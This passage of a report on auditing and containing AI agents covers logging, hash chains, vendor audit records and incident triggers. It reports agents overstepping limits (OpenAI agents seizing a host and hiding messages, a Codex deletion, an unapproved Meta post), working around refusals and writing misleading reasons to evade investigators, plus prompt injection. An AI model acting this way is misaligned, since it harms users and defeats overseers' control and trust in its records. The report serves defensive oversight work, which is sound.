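Other drafts deal with the user's consent. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* would name the specific agent when the user is asked to approve it, but the draft has expired. IETF's *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines evidence of consent with delegation across several agents. IETF's *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) is designed to preserve the user's original intent at every handover while limiting what each later agent may do.

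These drafts would make it easier to establish that Malik had authorised the complaints agent, but they would probably not settle whether she had authorised this refund. Somebody had to translate "clear the overdue complaints" into permission to issue refunds of up to £500, and Kasselman and colleagues explicitly leave that translation out of scope.

Research proposals have a similar limit. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe ARIA, a model that records every handover between agents as a separate relationship that others can verify cryptographically. Nian and colleagues find that earlier work on signed delegation tokens covers the moment of authorisation but not the whole run that follows, with its tool calls, retries and approvals.

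### Why a log of outputs is not enough

Even if every log named the agent correctly, the retailer's staff would still have to explain why it refunded the sofa. The agent could have issued the refund and apology because it misread the thread, followed a planted instruction, followed a badly worded line in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request), or received a wrong number from the order lookup. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs the model's input as it stood at 10:04 on Monday.

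That material changes quickly. The customer may delete an email, an administrator may correct the system prompt, and a vendor may replace the model without changing its name. Sardianos and colleagues warn that such silent changes may make it impossible to test afterwards what a vendor's model would have done under different conditions. The harness therefore has to save the following at the time:

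| What to record | Why the refund investigation needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and the settings that control randomness | Another version might have read the thread differently |
| System prompt and the user's instruction | They may contain a rule about old orders, or lack one |
| Retrieved documents and memory, as full text with their sources | A planted instruction would appear here, as would the sofa exchange |
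| Tool calls with all parameters and results | They separate a wrong order number chosen by the model from one supplied by the lookup tool |
| Permissions in force | An administrator may have changed the £500 limit since Monday |
| Approvals, refusals and retries | A refund that follows a refusal needs a different explanation from one that succeeds at once |
| Messages and handovers between agents | The mistake may have started with another agent |

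A company can store each version of a 20-page system prompt once and record only the version number for each task, as long as nobody can overwrite old versions.

Many agents ask the user to confirm an action in a pop-up window, and the harness then records a click. Kasselman and colleagues argue that this click is not authorisation by itself. They want the harness to turn it into a grant from the authorization server, for example by having the server send a request to the approver's phone. This would give investigators a record of the approval outside the agent's own software.

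The harness should also save any reasoning the model writes out, but investigators should treat it with caution. Sardianos and colleagues cite research showing that such explanations do not reliably match what produced the output. Their design stores an agent's account of its own behaviour as something else to explain, never as evidence of a cause.

Kasselman and colleagues also list the minimum fields for an audit record: the agent, the user it acts for, the tool or resource, the requested action, the decision on it, the time, a number that links related records, any risk assessment behind the decision, and any later withdrawal of access. With these fields, the bookkeeper's query on Wednesday could have led straight to the agent. They would not have explained the sofa, because the list omits the model version, the prompts and the retrieved text. This is not a fault in the draft, which is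 about authorisation, but a company that logged only these fields would have a poor record of why its agents acted.

### The refund and the five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues offer a way to test whether a set of records is good enough. They name five dimensions, each matching a question that an auditor has to answer. The table applies them to the refund, assuming that the retailer can obtain both the payment log and the trace, that the trace includes only successful steps, and that both are stored in ordinary databases.

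| Dimension | Auditor's question | Result for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Met: the trace has the full tool call, and the payment log confirms the payment |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context did it happen? | Partly met: the steps are in order, but refusals and retries are missing |
| Policy checkability | Do the records show whether the action complied? | Partly met: an auditor can check the £500 limit but not the manager's approval |
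| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Met only if staff can link the log line to the trace |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Not met: an administrator could change either record unnoticed |

Action recoverability requires a log to contain enough detail to reconstruct an action, not just show that it happened. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database query but omits the query's terms and the data it returned. They measure coverage as the share of relevant actions in the record, and recoverability as the share of necessary fields that survive for each action.

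The gap in lifecycle coverage could mislead the retailer. The agent might have first tried to refund the £40 lamp, been refused by the payment service because the order had closed, and then searched for an order it could refund. If the trace recorded only successful steps, this would look like a simple mix-up. The complete sequence would show the agent working around a refusal, which is far more worrying. If a trace shows no retries, either there were none or the harness failed to record them. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may be necessary, and they consider the problem open.

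The framework has two relevant weaknesses. It lets each organisation set its own pass marks, so two retailers with identical logs could disagree about whether their agents are auditable. It also concentrates on rules that a machine can check, such as a spending limit or a required approval. "Refund only the item that the customer complained about" is much harder for a machine to check. A £200 refund for the wrong chair could pass every automatic check in a system that scores well on all five dimensions, and a person would have to read the email to notice the mistake.

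Evidence integrity supports the other four dimensions, because an auditor cannot rely on any field that somebody may have rewritten. It is also among the most neglected, and only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered records that reveal tampering.

### How a hash-chained log reveals changes

The common technique for protecting a log relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always produces the same code, a change of one character produces a very different one, and nobody can in practice find a second text that produces the same code. A hash-chained log links its entries with these codes. Real ones are much longer than those in this example:

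1. The logging program writes the first entry, "10:03 read thread 118", and computes its hash, `7c1e`.
2. It writes the second entry, "10:04 refund £400", adds `7c1e` to it, and computes the hash of the two together, `b93a`.
3. It writes the third entry, "10:05 send apology", adds `b93a`, and computes `42f0`.
4. An auditor later recomputes every hash from the beginning and compares the results with the stored ones.

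If someone changes £400 to £40 in the second entry, that entry's hash is no longer `b93a`. The third entry still contains `b93a`, so the auditor can see that something before it has changed. A forger could recompute the second hash and every later one to make the chain look consistent again. To guard against this, the retailer has to send the latest hash at short intervals somewhere the forger cannot reach, such as an outside service. A rewritten chain will not match the hash held there. Comparing the chain with that hash also shows whether anyone has removed entries from the end, but only entries covered by the last hash sent.

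Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries undetected. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 is the hash chain. At level 3, the system also digitally signs entries or batches, so an outsider can verify them without relying on that system.

Level 3 need not slow an agent down noticeably. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call against policy before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The test ran 1,000 calls one after another, so it shows little about how Aegis would perform with thousands at once. Aegis also recorded the program that made each call more reliably than the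 chain of people and agents behind it.

A hash chain protects an entry only after it is written. If a faulty harness recorded £40 while sending £400 to the payment service, the chain would preserve the false figure. It would also preserve a wrong agent name or an approval that nobody gave. A signature shows only that the holder of a certain key wrote the entry.

### When the agents under investigation produce the record

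Sardianos and colleagues start their HANSARD design from this weakness. In current systems, they argue, "the record is produced by the suspects". The harness runs the agent and also writes the trace, the model supplies much of the text in it, and the vendor of both may be a party to the dispute. They consider three kinds of adversary:

- An outside attacker steers an agent with planted text and never touches the logging system.
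- An agent that expects an investigation writes innocent-sounding reasons, or influences other agents through channels that nobody records.
- A recorder that controls part of the logging system leaves out, reorders or invents entries.

Outsiders can also damage the record. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, a paper about a popular open-source agent, list attacker-controlled text in logs among the risks. For example, an email might contain a line that imitates a manager's approval, and a careless investigator could mistake it for a real entry. Li and colleagues add that an agent may reuse contaminated records in later sessions.

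The more hostile cases are a more serious concern for some agents than for others. A customer service agent with a mailbox and a payment tool probably has no way to reach its own logs. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion took control of a host machine and created an administrator account, which can usually be used to edit the logs stored on that machine. For agents with that much skill and access, a log on the same machine is weak evidence.

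HANSARD would record agents at five points they must pass to act: model calls, tool calls, messages to other agents, memory writes and delegations. Separate programs, called witnesses, do the recording. They take no instructions from the content they record, and they keep their signing keys in an isolated part of the hardware. They also label each piece of text with its source as it arrives, so an agent cannot later present a customer's email as an instruction from Malik.

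Each witness numbers its entries. If the entries for tool calls jump from 41 to 43, entry 42 is missing, and an alarm can go off as soon as entry 43 arrives. The numbering helps show whether the record is complete, which a hash chain does not. But it works only on channels that have a witness. A witness on the official channel between OpenAI's agents would have recorded none of the messages they left in Artifactory, although one on tool calls might have captured the uploads.

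A dishonest recorder is harder to guard against. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design can defeat one inside a single organisation, and propose that separate organisations keep records which investigators can compare. Under their rules, a finding could name a responsible party only if independent witnesses in different organisations supported it. The retailer already has a modest version of this, because the payment service, the agent's vendor and the email provider each log part of what happened in the same few minutes. If the trace shows a £40 refund and the payment log shows a £400 one, at least one record is wrong, and the bank statement will probably show which.

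HANSARD is a design, not a working system, and it leaves open whether anyone could afford it at full scale. One part would be cheap to adopt now. Before an agent starts work, its operator would sign and publish a "readiness profile" listing which channels it records, which known channels it does not, and how long it keeps the records. Investigators could then distinguish evidence the operator never planned to collect from evidence that has disappeared.

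### Privacy, secrets and cost

The best argument for recording everything is that nobody knows beforehand which detail will matter. The exchange about the sofa was irrelevant to the complaint until the agent acted on it. But a full trace of the agent's work that Monday would also contain the emails of 23 customers, with their addresses and anything else they mentioned. If every engineer can read the logs, they can all read those emails, even if the retailer restricts access to the complaints mailbox.

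Credentials in logs are even more dangerous, because anyone who finds a bearer token can use it. Li and colleagues include such leaks among the familiar weaknesses of deployed agents. Kasselman and colleagues recommend recording a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself. The harness should also remove passwords and keys from tool results before it writes the log entry.

Deleting text from an entry in a hash-chained log breaks the chain. The retailer can avoid this by storing the emails separately and putting only their hashes in the chain. It can then delete an email after a fixed period without damaging the log. If the customer later produces her own copy, the retailer can check it against the hash to see whether it is the text that the agent read. Sardianos and colleagues similarly set separate retention periods for content and hashes, since hashes take up little space even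 when kept for years. However, hashes give little protection to short, predictable values. Anyone can compute the hash of every possible phone number and look for a match, unless the retailer mixes in a secret random value before hashing.

Storage cost is a weaker objection than privacy, at least for text. The following illustrative estimate assumes a company whose agents complete 5,000 tasks a day, with 12 model calls and 10 tool calls per task. Each model call includes the whole conversation so far, which averages 80 kilobytes (kB) and reaches 160 kB by the end. Storage costs 2p per gigabyte (GB) per month, and the company keeps everything uncompressed for 183 days.

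| What the company keeps | Per task | Per day | After six months | Monthly cost by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 1 kB line per tool call | 10 kB | 0.05 GB | 9 GB | £0.18 |
| Full text, each piece stored once | 160 kB | 0.8 GB | 146 GB | £3 |
| Full text of every call to the model | 960 kB | 4.8 GB | 878 GB | £18 |
| The same, plus 50 screenshots of 500 kB | 26 MB | 130 GB | 24,000 GB | £475 |

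Screenshots, which matter for agents that operate a web browser, are the only item that adds noticeably to the bill. A searchable logging service would cost considerably more than plain storage, and the staff time needed to remove personal data and control access would probably cost even more. This estimate excludes the computing costs of HANSARD's witnesses and repeated test runs. Still, the price of storage is a poor reason for a company to discard the text of its agents' work after a week.

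### How long to keep the records

Records can remain useful for more than a month. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach only after 54 days, and if it had deleted its traces after 30 days, it would have had nothing to search.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26(6) requires organisations that use these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 places a similar duty on the systems' providers. For most high-risk uses, the Act describes the purposes of logging but does not list the fields to record, so a log could satisfy the six-month rule and still lack the system prompt or the retrieved text. Sardianos and colleagues consider six months short, given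 how long intruders stay undetected and how long lawsuits last.

The starting date of these duties may have changed, so a company should check it in the current consolidated text of the Act rather than in older guides. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and Kurtz and Krawiecka still gave that date in April 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

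The refund agent would probably fall outside these duties, because the Act does not list ordinary customer complaints as a high-risk use. The retailer would have to choose how long to keep its records, without keeping personal data longer than data protection law allows. It could reasonably keep full traces for six months, and log lines and hashes for several years. The traces would then still be available after a delay like the one in the Medicare case, and the retailer could still use the hashes to check any copy of an email that turned up later.

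## How organisations trace agent actions today

Few companies build their own recording systems. A retailer that rents its servers, keeps its code on GitHub and buys its agents from OpenAI or Anthropic depends mostly on the records those suppliers produce. Several suppliers now mark agents' actions in their logs, but usually only when the agent connects in the way the supplier expected, and often only after an administrator has turned on a setting. The product details below come from the suppliers' own documentation, which describes how features are meant to work, and some of the features are still previews.

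### Cloud platforms

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, storage and databases, has an audit log called CloudTrail. Agents can reach AWS services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. An MCP server turns an agent's tool call into an ordinary request to the service. AWS runs several MCP servers itself, and the main one gives agents access to more than 15,000 AWS operations.

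Suppose a developer's agent reads a stored file through that server. In shortened form, AWS's sample log entry for such a request looks like this:

```
eventName        GetObject
userIdentity     DeveloperRole / developer-session
invokedBy        aws-mcp
sourceIPAddress  aws-mcp
userAgent        aws-mcp
```

The second line identifies the developer's role and session, and the last three show that the request came through the MCP server. An investigator can separate the agent's requests from the developer's own, even though both used the same login. AWS also attaches a matching label that callers cannot fake to each request. Administrators can use this label to write rules, such as one that lets developers delete files but refuses the same request from their agents.

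The entry no longer shows which computer the request came from, because the server's name has replaced the network address. CloudTrail can also record a separate entry for the tool call, with an exact copy of its parameters, the response and a session number. If the developer connected the agent through an OAuth login, another identifier links back to that login. The sample entries have no field for what the developer asked the agent to do.

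AWS classifies requests made through its MCP servers as "data events", which CloudTrail saves only if the customer has turned on logging for them. A company that hasn't will find no CloudTrail entry for the agent's requests, which is worse than the misleading log entry in the refund case.

Most coding agents can also bypass the MCP server by running commands in a shell, the text interface to a computer. An agent that deletes a file with AWS's command-line program uses the developer's stored credentials, so CloudTrail records the deletion as the developer's. AWS acknowledges that its labels and the rules based on them cover only the MCP path. This matters most when a rule blocks the agent on that path, because the agent may then try the shell. The log would show a refused request with a label, followed by a successful one without it.

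Companies that run their own MCP servers must add the labels themselves. The server requests temporary credentials with a tag such as `AccessType: AI`, and an investigator uses the session name to connect that request to later ones. These tags are less trustworthy than those AWS adds, because they are reliable only if nobody has altered the server's code.

Microsoft Entra ID, a login service used by many companies, can give each agent an identity based on a template, or "blueprint". Its audit log includes a field called `agentType`, which distinguishes ordinary users and programs from running agents, blueprints, and user accounts created for agents. Another field, `blueprintId`, identifies the blueprint. During containment, responders who find one faulty agent can use this field to search for all the others built from the same blueprint.

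These fields help only if the company's monitoring software reads them. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing rules, dashboards and alerts do not recognise the new values. Software that fetches the audit log automatically must add a special header to receive the value for an agent's user account. Entra records only sign-ins and changes to accounts and permissions. The security company Red Canary gives the example of an agent that sends a suspicious email on a user's behalf. Responders would also need the mail system's records to investigate that email.

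Google comes closest to keeping the delegation record described in the previous section. An agent on its hosting service, Agent Runtime, can have an identity that names the organisation, the project and the individual agent. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, if the customer has enabled logging, the logs show both the agent and the user when the agent acts on a user's behalf. Google also ties the agent's token to the agent's runtime environment, so someone who steals it cannot use it elsewhere, as they could with an ordinary bearer token.

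When a Google agent acts on its own authority, such as in a nightly clean-up job, the log identifies only the agent. The company then needs its own list of who is responsible for each agent. Even an ordinary user's entry may lack a name, because Google Cloud sometimes removes email addresses from audit logs for privacy. Agents deployed without the identity option still run under a service account.

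### Commits and sessions on GitHub

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, works in the background on tasks users assign. It saves its changes as commits and proposes them in a pull request, which a person must review before merging the changes into the main code. Every commit names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced that the commit message would also link to the full session log. GitHub signs the commits, so a reader can check that they came from the agent and that nobody has changed them since.

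The audit log covers other actions, such as opening a pull request. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists the main fields:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `action` | What the agent did, for example `pull_request.create` |
| `actor_is_agent` | Always true for these events |
| `agent_session_id` | The number of the session that produced the event |
| `user` | The person who initiated it |

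An investigator who finds a faulty line of code can trace it to the commit and then to the session, whose log records what the agent was doing. But the audit log goes back only 180 days, so a company that may need older events has to copy them elsewhere.

The person named may not have asked for the change. Copilot can also run as an "automation", on a schedule or in response to an event, and GitHub attributes that work to whoever created the automation. An engineer who set one up in March may be named on an October change that she knew nothing about. An investigator should check how the session started before asking her why she wanted the change.

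GitHub's audit log omits prompts from Copilot sessions on developers' own computers, where much of their work with Copilot takes place. In July 2026, GitHub began to fill this gap with a feed of prompts, responses and tool calls from cloud agents, the command line and several code editors (*Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*, 2026). The feed is available only to large customers that manage their users' accounts, and an administrator has to enable it. Customers can send the feed continuously to their own log store or request records, but requests reach back only 48 hours, so a company that relied on them could not retrieve a Friday afternoon session on Monday morning.

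The documented fields in this feed include the user's number and a request number, but not the session number from the audit log. Unless the session number appears in the recorded text, an investigator has to match prompts to audit events by user and time.

All these labels belong to Copilot. If a developer runs another company's agent on her laptop and it uploads code with her credentials, GitHub normally treats the upload as hers.

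### Audit exports from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic let business customers export records of how their staff use the companies' models and agents. The two services differ most in how long they keep the data.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get full records | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers | Claude Enterprise customers |
| Coding agents | Prompts, responses and tool calls in Codex | Prompts, responses, tool calls and their results in Claude Code, with exceptions |
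| Other agents | Runs, memory access and calls to connected apps by workspace agents | Sessions in Cowork, an agent for office work, and in several other apps |
| Delay before a record is available | Minutes | Up to one minute for the list of events |
| Storage period | 30 days | 6 years for the list of events and, by default, for sessions on users' machines |

OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* advises customers who need to keep logs for more than 30 days to download them continuously. Otherwise, the logs of a breach discovered as late as the Medicare one would no longer be available to export. Elastic, whose software stores and searches logs, offers a connector that does the downloading. It can't retrieve logs that OpenAI no longer holds when the customer installs it, so a company has to set it up before an incident.

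OpenAI describes these logs as append-only, which would put them at level 1 on Nian and colleagues' four-level scale. The logs also record changes to a workspace's Codex policies, so an investigator can check whether an administrator loosened the agent's restrictions shortly before an incident. Only the workspace owner can grant access to conversation messages, so if the owner is unavailable when an incident begins, responders may have to work without those messages.

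Anthropic offers two kinds of record. The Activity Feed lists events such as logins, new chats and file uploads, but omits the text of prompts and responses, which is in the session transcripts. If a customer turns the service off, the feed stops recording and nobody can recover the missing events, although the feed does show who turned it off and when.

When a session runs on a user's machine, Anthropic captures a transcript of it as requests reach its servers. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* explains that the transcript covers the request to Claude and Claude's output, but not events on the device. If Claude Code starts a script that changes 200 files, the transcript will contain the command and any text the script returned, but it will list the changes only if the script printed them.

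Anthropic captures transcripts of Claude Code sessions when a developer signs in with her company's Claude Enterprise account, but not when she uses an API key or runs Claude Code through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platform. Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud are also missing. A missing transcript is therefore weak evidence that no agent was involved.

Even a captured transcript lacks some of the information an investigator would want. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* lists several omissions, including the model's thinking, the definitions of its tools and, for sessions on users' machines, the system prompt. In the refund case, an investigator could use such a transcript to find a planted instruction in the customer's email, but not to rule out a badly worded line in the system prompt. For that, the retailer would have to keep its own copy of the prompt.

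Anthropic cuts each tool input and each piece of text in a tool result to 10,000 bytes by default. An investigator can request up to about a megabyte, and should do so before concluding that a long email thread contained no planted instruction. Anthropic recommends that companies store each exported record with its source, the query that retrieved it, the time and a hash, so that they can later show where the evidence came from.

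### Traces under OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Programs that follow it can pass a trace number along with their requests, so records from several programs form one trace. Its conventions for generative AI define common names for fields such as the model, the response and the tool call. A company that uses agents from several vendors can then search all their traces in the same way.

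Claude Code uses some of these names alongside its own. The fields documented in Anthropic's *Monitoring* include these:

| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| `session.id` and `prompt.id` | Which session and which user prompt led to an event |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | Which model the agent asked for |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Which records belong to the same tool call |
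| `agent_id` and `parent_agent_id` | Which sub-agent acted, and which agent started it |
| `decision` and `source` | Whether the tool call was allowed, and on what basis |

The last pair is especially useful because the `source` field records how a command came to be allowed. A developer may have approved it when the agent asked or given standing permission weeks earlier, or an administrator's settings may have allowed it without asking anyone. An ordinary log would record only that the command ran.

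Claude Code exports none of this data until someone enables it. Even then, it leaves out the text of prompts, commands and tool results unless the company turns on further settings. Without them, a trace can show that the agent ran a shell command at 14:06 and that it succeeded after three seconds, but not the full command. This default protects personal data and passwords but leaves out most of the information needed to explain an action. The exporter runs on developers' own machines, and they can switch off parts of it unless administrators have locked the settings.

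If a company's application starts Claude Code through Anthropic's software development kit, the kit passes the application's trace ID to the agent, so the agent's steps appear in the application's trace. This tracing is still in beta, and Anthropic may change the field names. The trace can extend into another service only if that service accepts and saves the ID, and AWS's sample CloudTrail entries have no field for it.

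### One change to a production setting

This invented case shows how well these records fit together. At 14:02 on a Tuesday, Reyes, an engineer, asks Copilot to raise the refund limit for store managers to £800. The retailer's settings file contains several limits, and Copilot raises the one for the complaints agent instead. Novak, a colleague, reviews the change and merges it at 15:10. The retailer's deployment program then uploads the settings file to AWS, where the payment service reads it. On Thursday the bookkeeper finds that the complaints agent has issued a £750 refund, although its limit should have been £500.

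The investigators start with the production system and work backwards. They find these records, assuming that the retailer has enabled data events in CloudTrail:

```
AWS CloudTrail
Tue 15:14:09  PutObject  file=refund-settings
              role=deploy-production  session=deploy

GitHub commit and audit log
Tue 14:06:31  commit 9f2c1b  author=Copilot  co-author=reyes
              Agent-Logs-Url: link to session 41d7
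Tue 14:06:40  pull_request.create  actor_is_agent=true
              agent_session_id=41d7  user=reyes

Copilot session log
Tue 14:02:15  session 41d7  task: "Raise the refund limit
              for store managers to 800"
```

Both GitHub records show that session 41d7 produced the commit. Comparing Reyes's request in the session log with Copilot's change in the commit reveals the mistake within minutes.

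The CloudTrail entry is much harder to connect to the commit. It records the deployment program's role and the file's name, but doesn't include the file's contents or a commit number. It also has no agent label, because an ordinary program uploaded the file directly. Novak merged Copilot's change four minutes before the upload, but another engineer merged a different change to the same file at 15:12, so the upload could have included either change or both. A saved copy of the uploaded file would show which changes it included, and the deployment program's own log might too, but without them the investigators can only guess from the timestamps.

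The retailer could easily close this gap by having its deployment program include the commit number in the session name, for example `deploy-9f2c1b`. CloudTrail records the session name with each request, so the entry for the upload would include the commit number. The program chooses the name itself, so the name is a convenient reference but doesn't prove which commit was uploaded.

If Reyes had used Claude Code on her laptop to change the setting directly, the weak link would be elsewhere. The table compares the routes:

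| Records to connect | What connects them | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot session and GitHub commit | The link in the commit message | Shared identifier |
| Copilot session and GitHub audit event | `agent_session_id` | Shared identifier |
| GitHub commit and AWS upload, as set up here | A merge at 15:10 and an upload at 15:14 | Guess from timestamps |
| The same, with the commit number in the session name | `9f2c1b` | Shared identifier |
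| Claude Code tool call and AWS's tool-call entry | User, parameters and time | Strong match if the parameters are unusual |
| Claude Code shell command and AWS entry | User and time, plus the command if Claude Code saved it | Often a guess |

Claude Code and AWS each assign an ID to the tool call or session, but AWS's sample entry has no field for Claude Code's ID. The investigators could instead compare the parameters, which AWS copies exactly, but only if the retailer has set Claude Code to save tool details. Otherwise, Claude Code's records don't include the parameters.

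Anthropic suggests matching its exports to other logs by the user's number or email address, the network address, the type of client software, and the time. The network address would not help with requests that AWS's MCP server passes on, because their log entries contain the server's name instead. Matching by time also becomes less reliable as agents get faster. AWS warns that an agent can make thousands of requests in seconds. At that rate, a one-second clock difference between two systems could leave hundreds of candidates for each match.

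### Missing entries and unapproved posts

Logs can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reads a company's files to answer questions, and Microsoft's audit log is supposed to list those files. In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found that when he asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, Copilot read the file but the log did not show the access. Microsoft fixed the defect in August. Korman published his findings after the company told him it did not plan to notify customers.

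This was a serious failure for investigators, because the log looks the same whether an entry is missing or nobody opened the file. A company that had searched its log to find out who read a leaked document could have cleared the wrong person. The fix could not restore entries that Microsoft had never written. Customers can catch such defects by having an agent open a test file every day and checking that the log records it. They should vary the request, because a test that always asked for a link would have missed this defect.

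In a March 2026 incident at Meta, an engineer used an AI agent to analyse a technical question that an employee had asked on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta told The Verge that nobody had mishandled user data.

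Meta said that a footer identified the agent's post as automated and that the employee's reply showed that they knew this. Both claims come from Meta, which had an interest in presenting the employee's decision as the cause. But if its account is right, labelling the author more clearly would not have prevented the incident. Showing whether a person had approved the answer might have helped more, since a reader could easily assume that an engineer had checked a reply sent by his own agent.

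The incident also shows a limit of every product described above. The agent only gave advice, and a person then made the change that exposed the data. An audit log of the affected system would presumably name that person, correctly. Investigators had to know about the forum post to discover the agent's part. A company that wants to trace such cases should ask staff to link the advice they relied on when they record a change, as many already do with support tickets.

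### What surveys of security staff can establish

The Cloud Security Alliance found that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's. Respondents gave one answer for their whole organisation, although its ability to do this can differ between tools. A company might identify every Copilot commit and every request through AWS's MCP servers but be unable to tell its developers' shell commands from their agents', so two equally well-informed managers there could give opposite answers.

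The survey's figures on accounts are probably more reliable, because administrators know which logins they have given to agents. Since 43% relied on shared service accounts and 31% on human identities, between 43% and 74% did at least one of the two, depending on the overlap. The 68% falls within that range, so the answers are consistent. This does not confirm the 68%, since some companies with shared accounts may have good traces elsewhere, and others may have agents that their security staff do not know about.

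Aembit sponsored the survey, which is a reason for caution about a broad word like "clearly" that respondents can interpret by their own standards. The survey is reasonable evidence that many security staff lack confidence in their records, but it doesn't show how often they would fail to trace a particular action, because nobody asked them to trace one.

A company can measure how well it traces agent actions with little effort. It could pick 20 recent changes to its production systems, ten of them made by agents, and give the log entries to a responder who was not involved in the changes. The responder would identify which changes came from an agent and, for each of those, name the agent, the person it acted for and the instruction that led to the change. The company could also record how long each answer took and whether the responder relied on a shared identifier or on matching times.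 If the responder traces all the Copilot commits but none of the shell commands, the shell command records need improving first.

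## Recognising an incident and stopping the agent

Good records help after an incident, but to limit the damage, someone has to notice that an agent is doing harm while there is still time to act, and know how to stop it.

### Why the first signs look like ordinary work

Most security tools look for break-ins, so they can miss harm done through an agent with a genuine login. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who manipulates a customer service chatbot into revealing another user's data, while network monitoring records only a successful request.

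Incidents are even harder to recognise when there is no attacker. According to RockCyber, in July 2026 a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent ran a command that deleted most of the user's home directory. Deleting files is a normal part of a clean-up, so an alert on every delete command would go off constantly. This deletion was recognisable as a mistake because the files lay outside the project the user had named.

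An agent can cause an incident even when each step it takes is permitted. Suppose the complaints agent looks up a customer's order history, saves it as a file and emails the file to the address in the complaint. The retailer permits all three steps, but together they are a data breach if the address belongs to someone else. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, remarks that an approval record might list 47 approvals without showing what the approved steps lead to. A monitor therefore has to compare the whole sequence with the original request. RockCyber adds that the monitor has to check across sessions, because an agent can store an access key in its memory one day and write it into production code much later.

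Even an obvious signal can reach people who see only their own part of the problem. Engineers may treat it as an outage, the security team as an odd login and AI researchers as an interesting finding. OpenAI concluded after the Hugging Face intrusion that agents' behaviour does not always fit its existing safety or security categories. Meghnagi and colleagues identify at least four natural owners of an AI incident: security operations, the AI platform team, the application's owner, and the privacy or legal office. Unless the company has decided beforehand who does what, each can reasonably assume that another is handling it.

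### When to declare an incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot.

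The definition is also hard for responders to apply, because they rarely know at the start whether someone planted an instruction. Triggers work better if they describe what staff or software can observe and leave the cause to be determined later. The agencies' other new category, the near-miss, is more useful at this stage. It covers events that presented a reasonably foreseeable risk of an incident, and would probably have included the port sweeps that OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June.

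IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends fixed thresholds for unauthorised access, network scanning, use of credentials, attempts to bypass controls, and persistence, which means leaving something behind to regain access later. IANS, a security advisory firm, wants each threshold to have a response decided in advance. For the furniture retailer, a workable set might look like this:

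| What staff or a monitor observes | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| One small, reversible action outside the task, such as a refund for the wrong item | Pause that session and check the agent's other recent actions the same day |
| The same unexplained action in two or more sessions | Pause every copy of the agent and declare an incident |
| A refused action, then a different route to the same result | Pause every copy of the agent and declare an incident |
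| Use of a login or key that nobody gave the agent | Halt the agent, cancel its access and declare an incident |
| A new account, a new scheduled job or a change to logging that nobody requested | Halt the agent, cancel its access and declare an incident |
| Uninstructed access to another organisation's systems | The same, and call the legal team |
| A monitor that stops reporting while the agent is running | Pause the agent until the monitor works again |

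The last row follows the agencies' practices. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that these call for shutdown policies covering monitor outages and tampering. Meghnagi and colleagues advise judging severity by both what the agent did and what it could have reached. For example, a wrong refund is more urgent if the same agent can change customers' bank details.

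Low thresholds produce false alarms. If the retailer's agents complete 5,000 tasks a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in 500, staff will receive ten false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, that is two and a half hours of work. If there is one real incident a month, staff will see about 300 false alarms for every real alert and will probably start dismissing alerts without reading them properly.

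A pause should be much easier to order than a full incident response. Suppose that pausing the complaints agent for half an hour costs £50 in delayed work, while a faulty agent could lose £2,000 in the same time. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 2.5%. The calculation would be very different for an agent whose interruption could itself hurt someone, such as one in a hospital.

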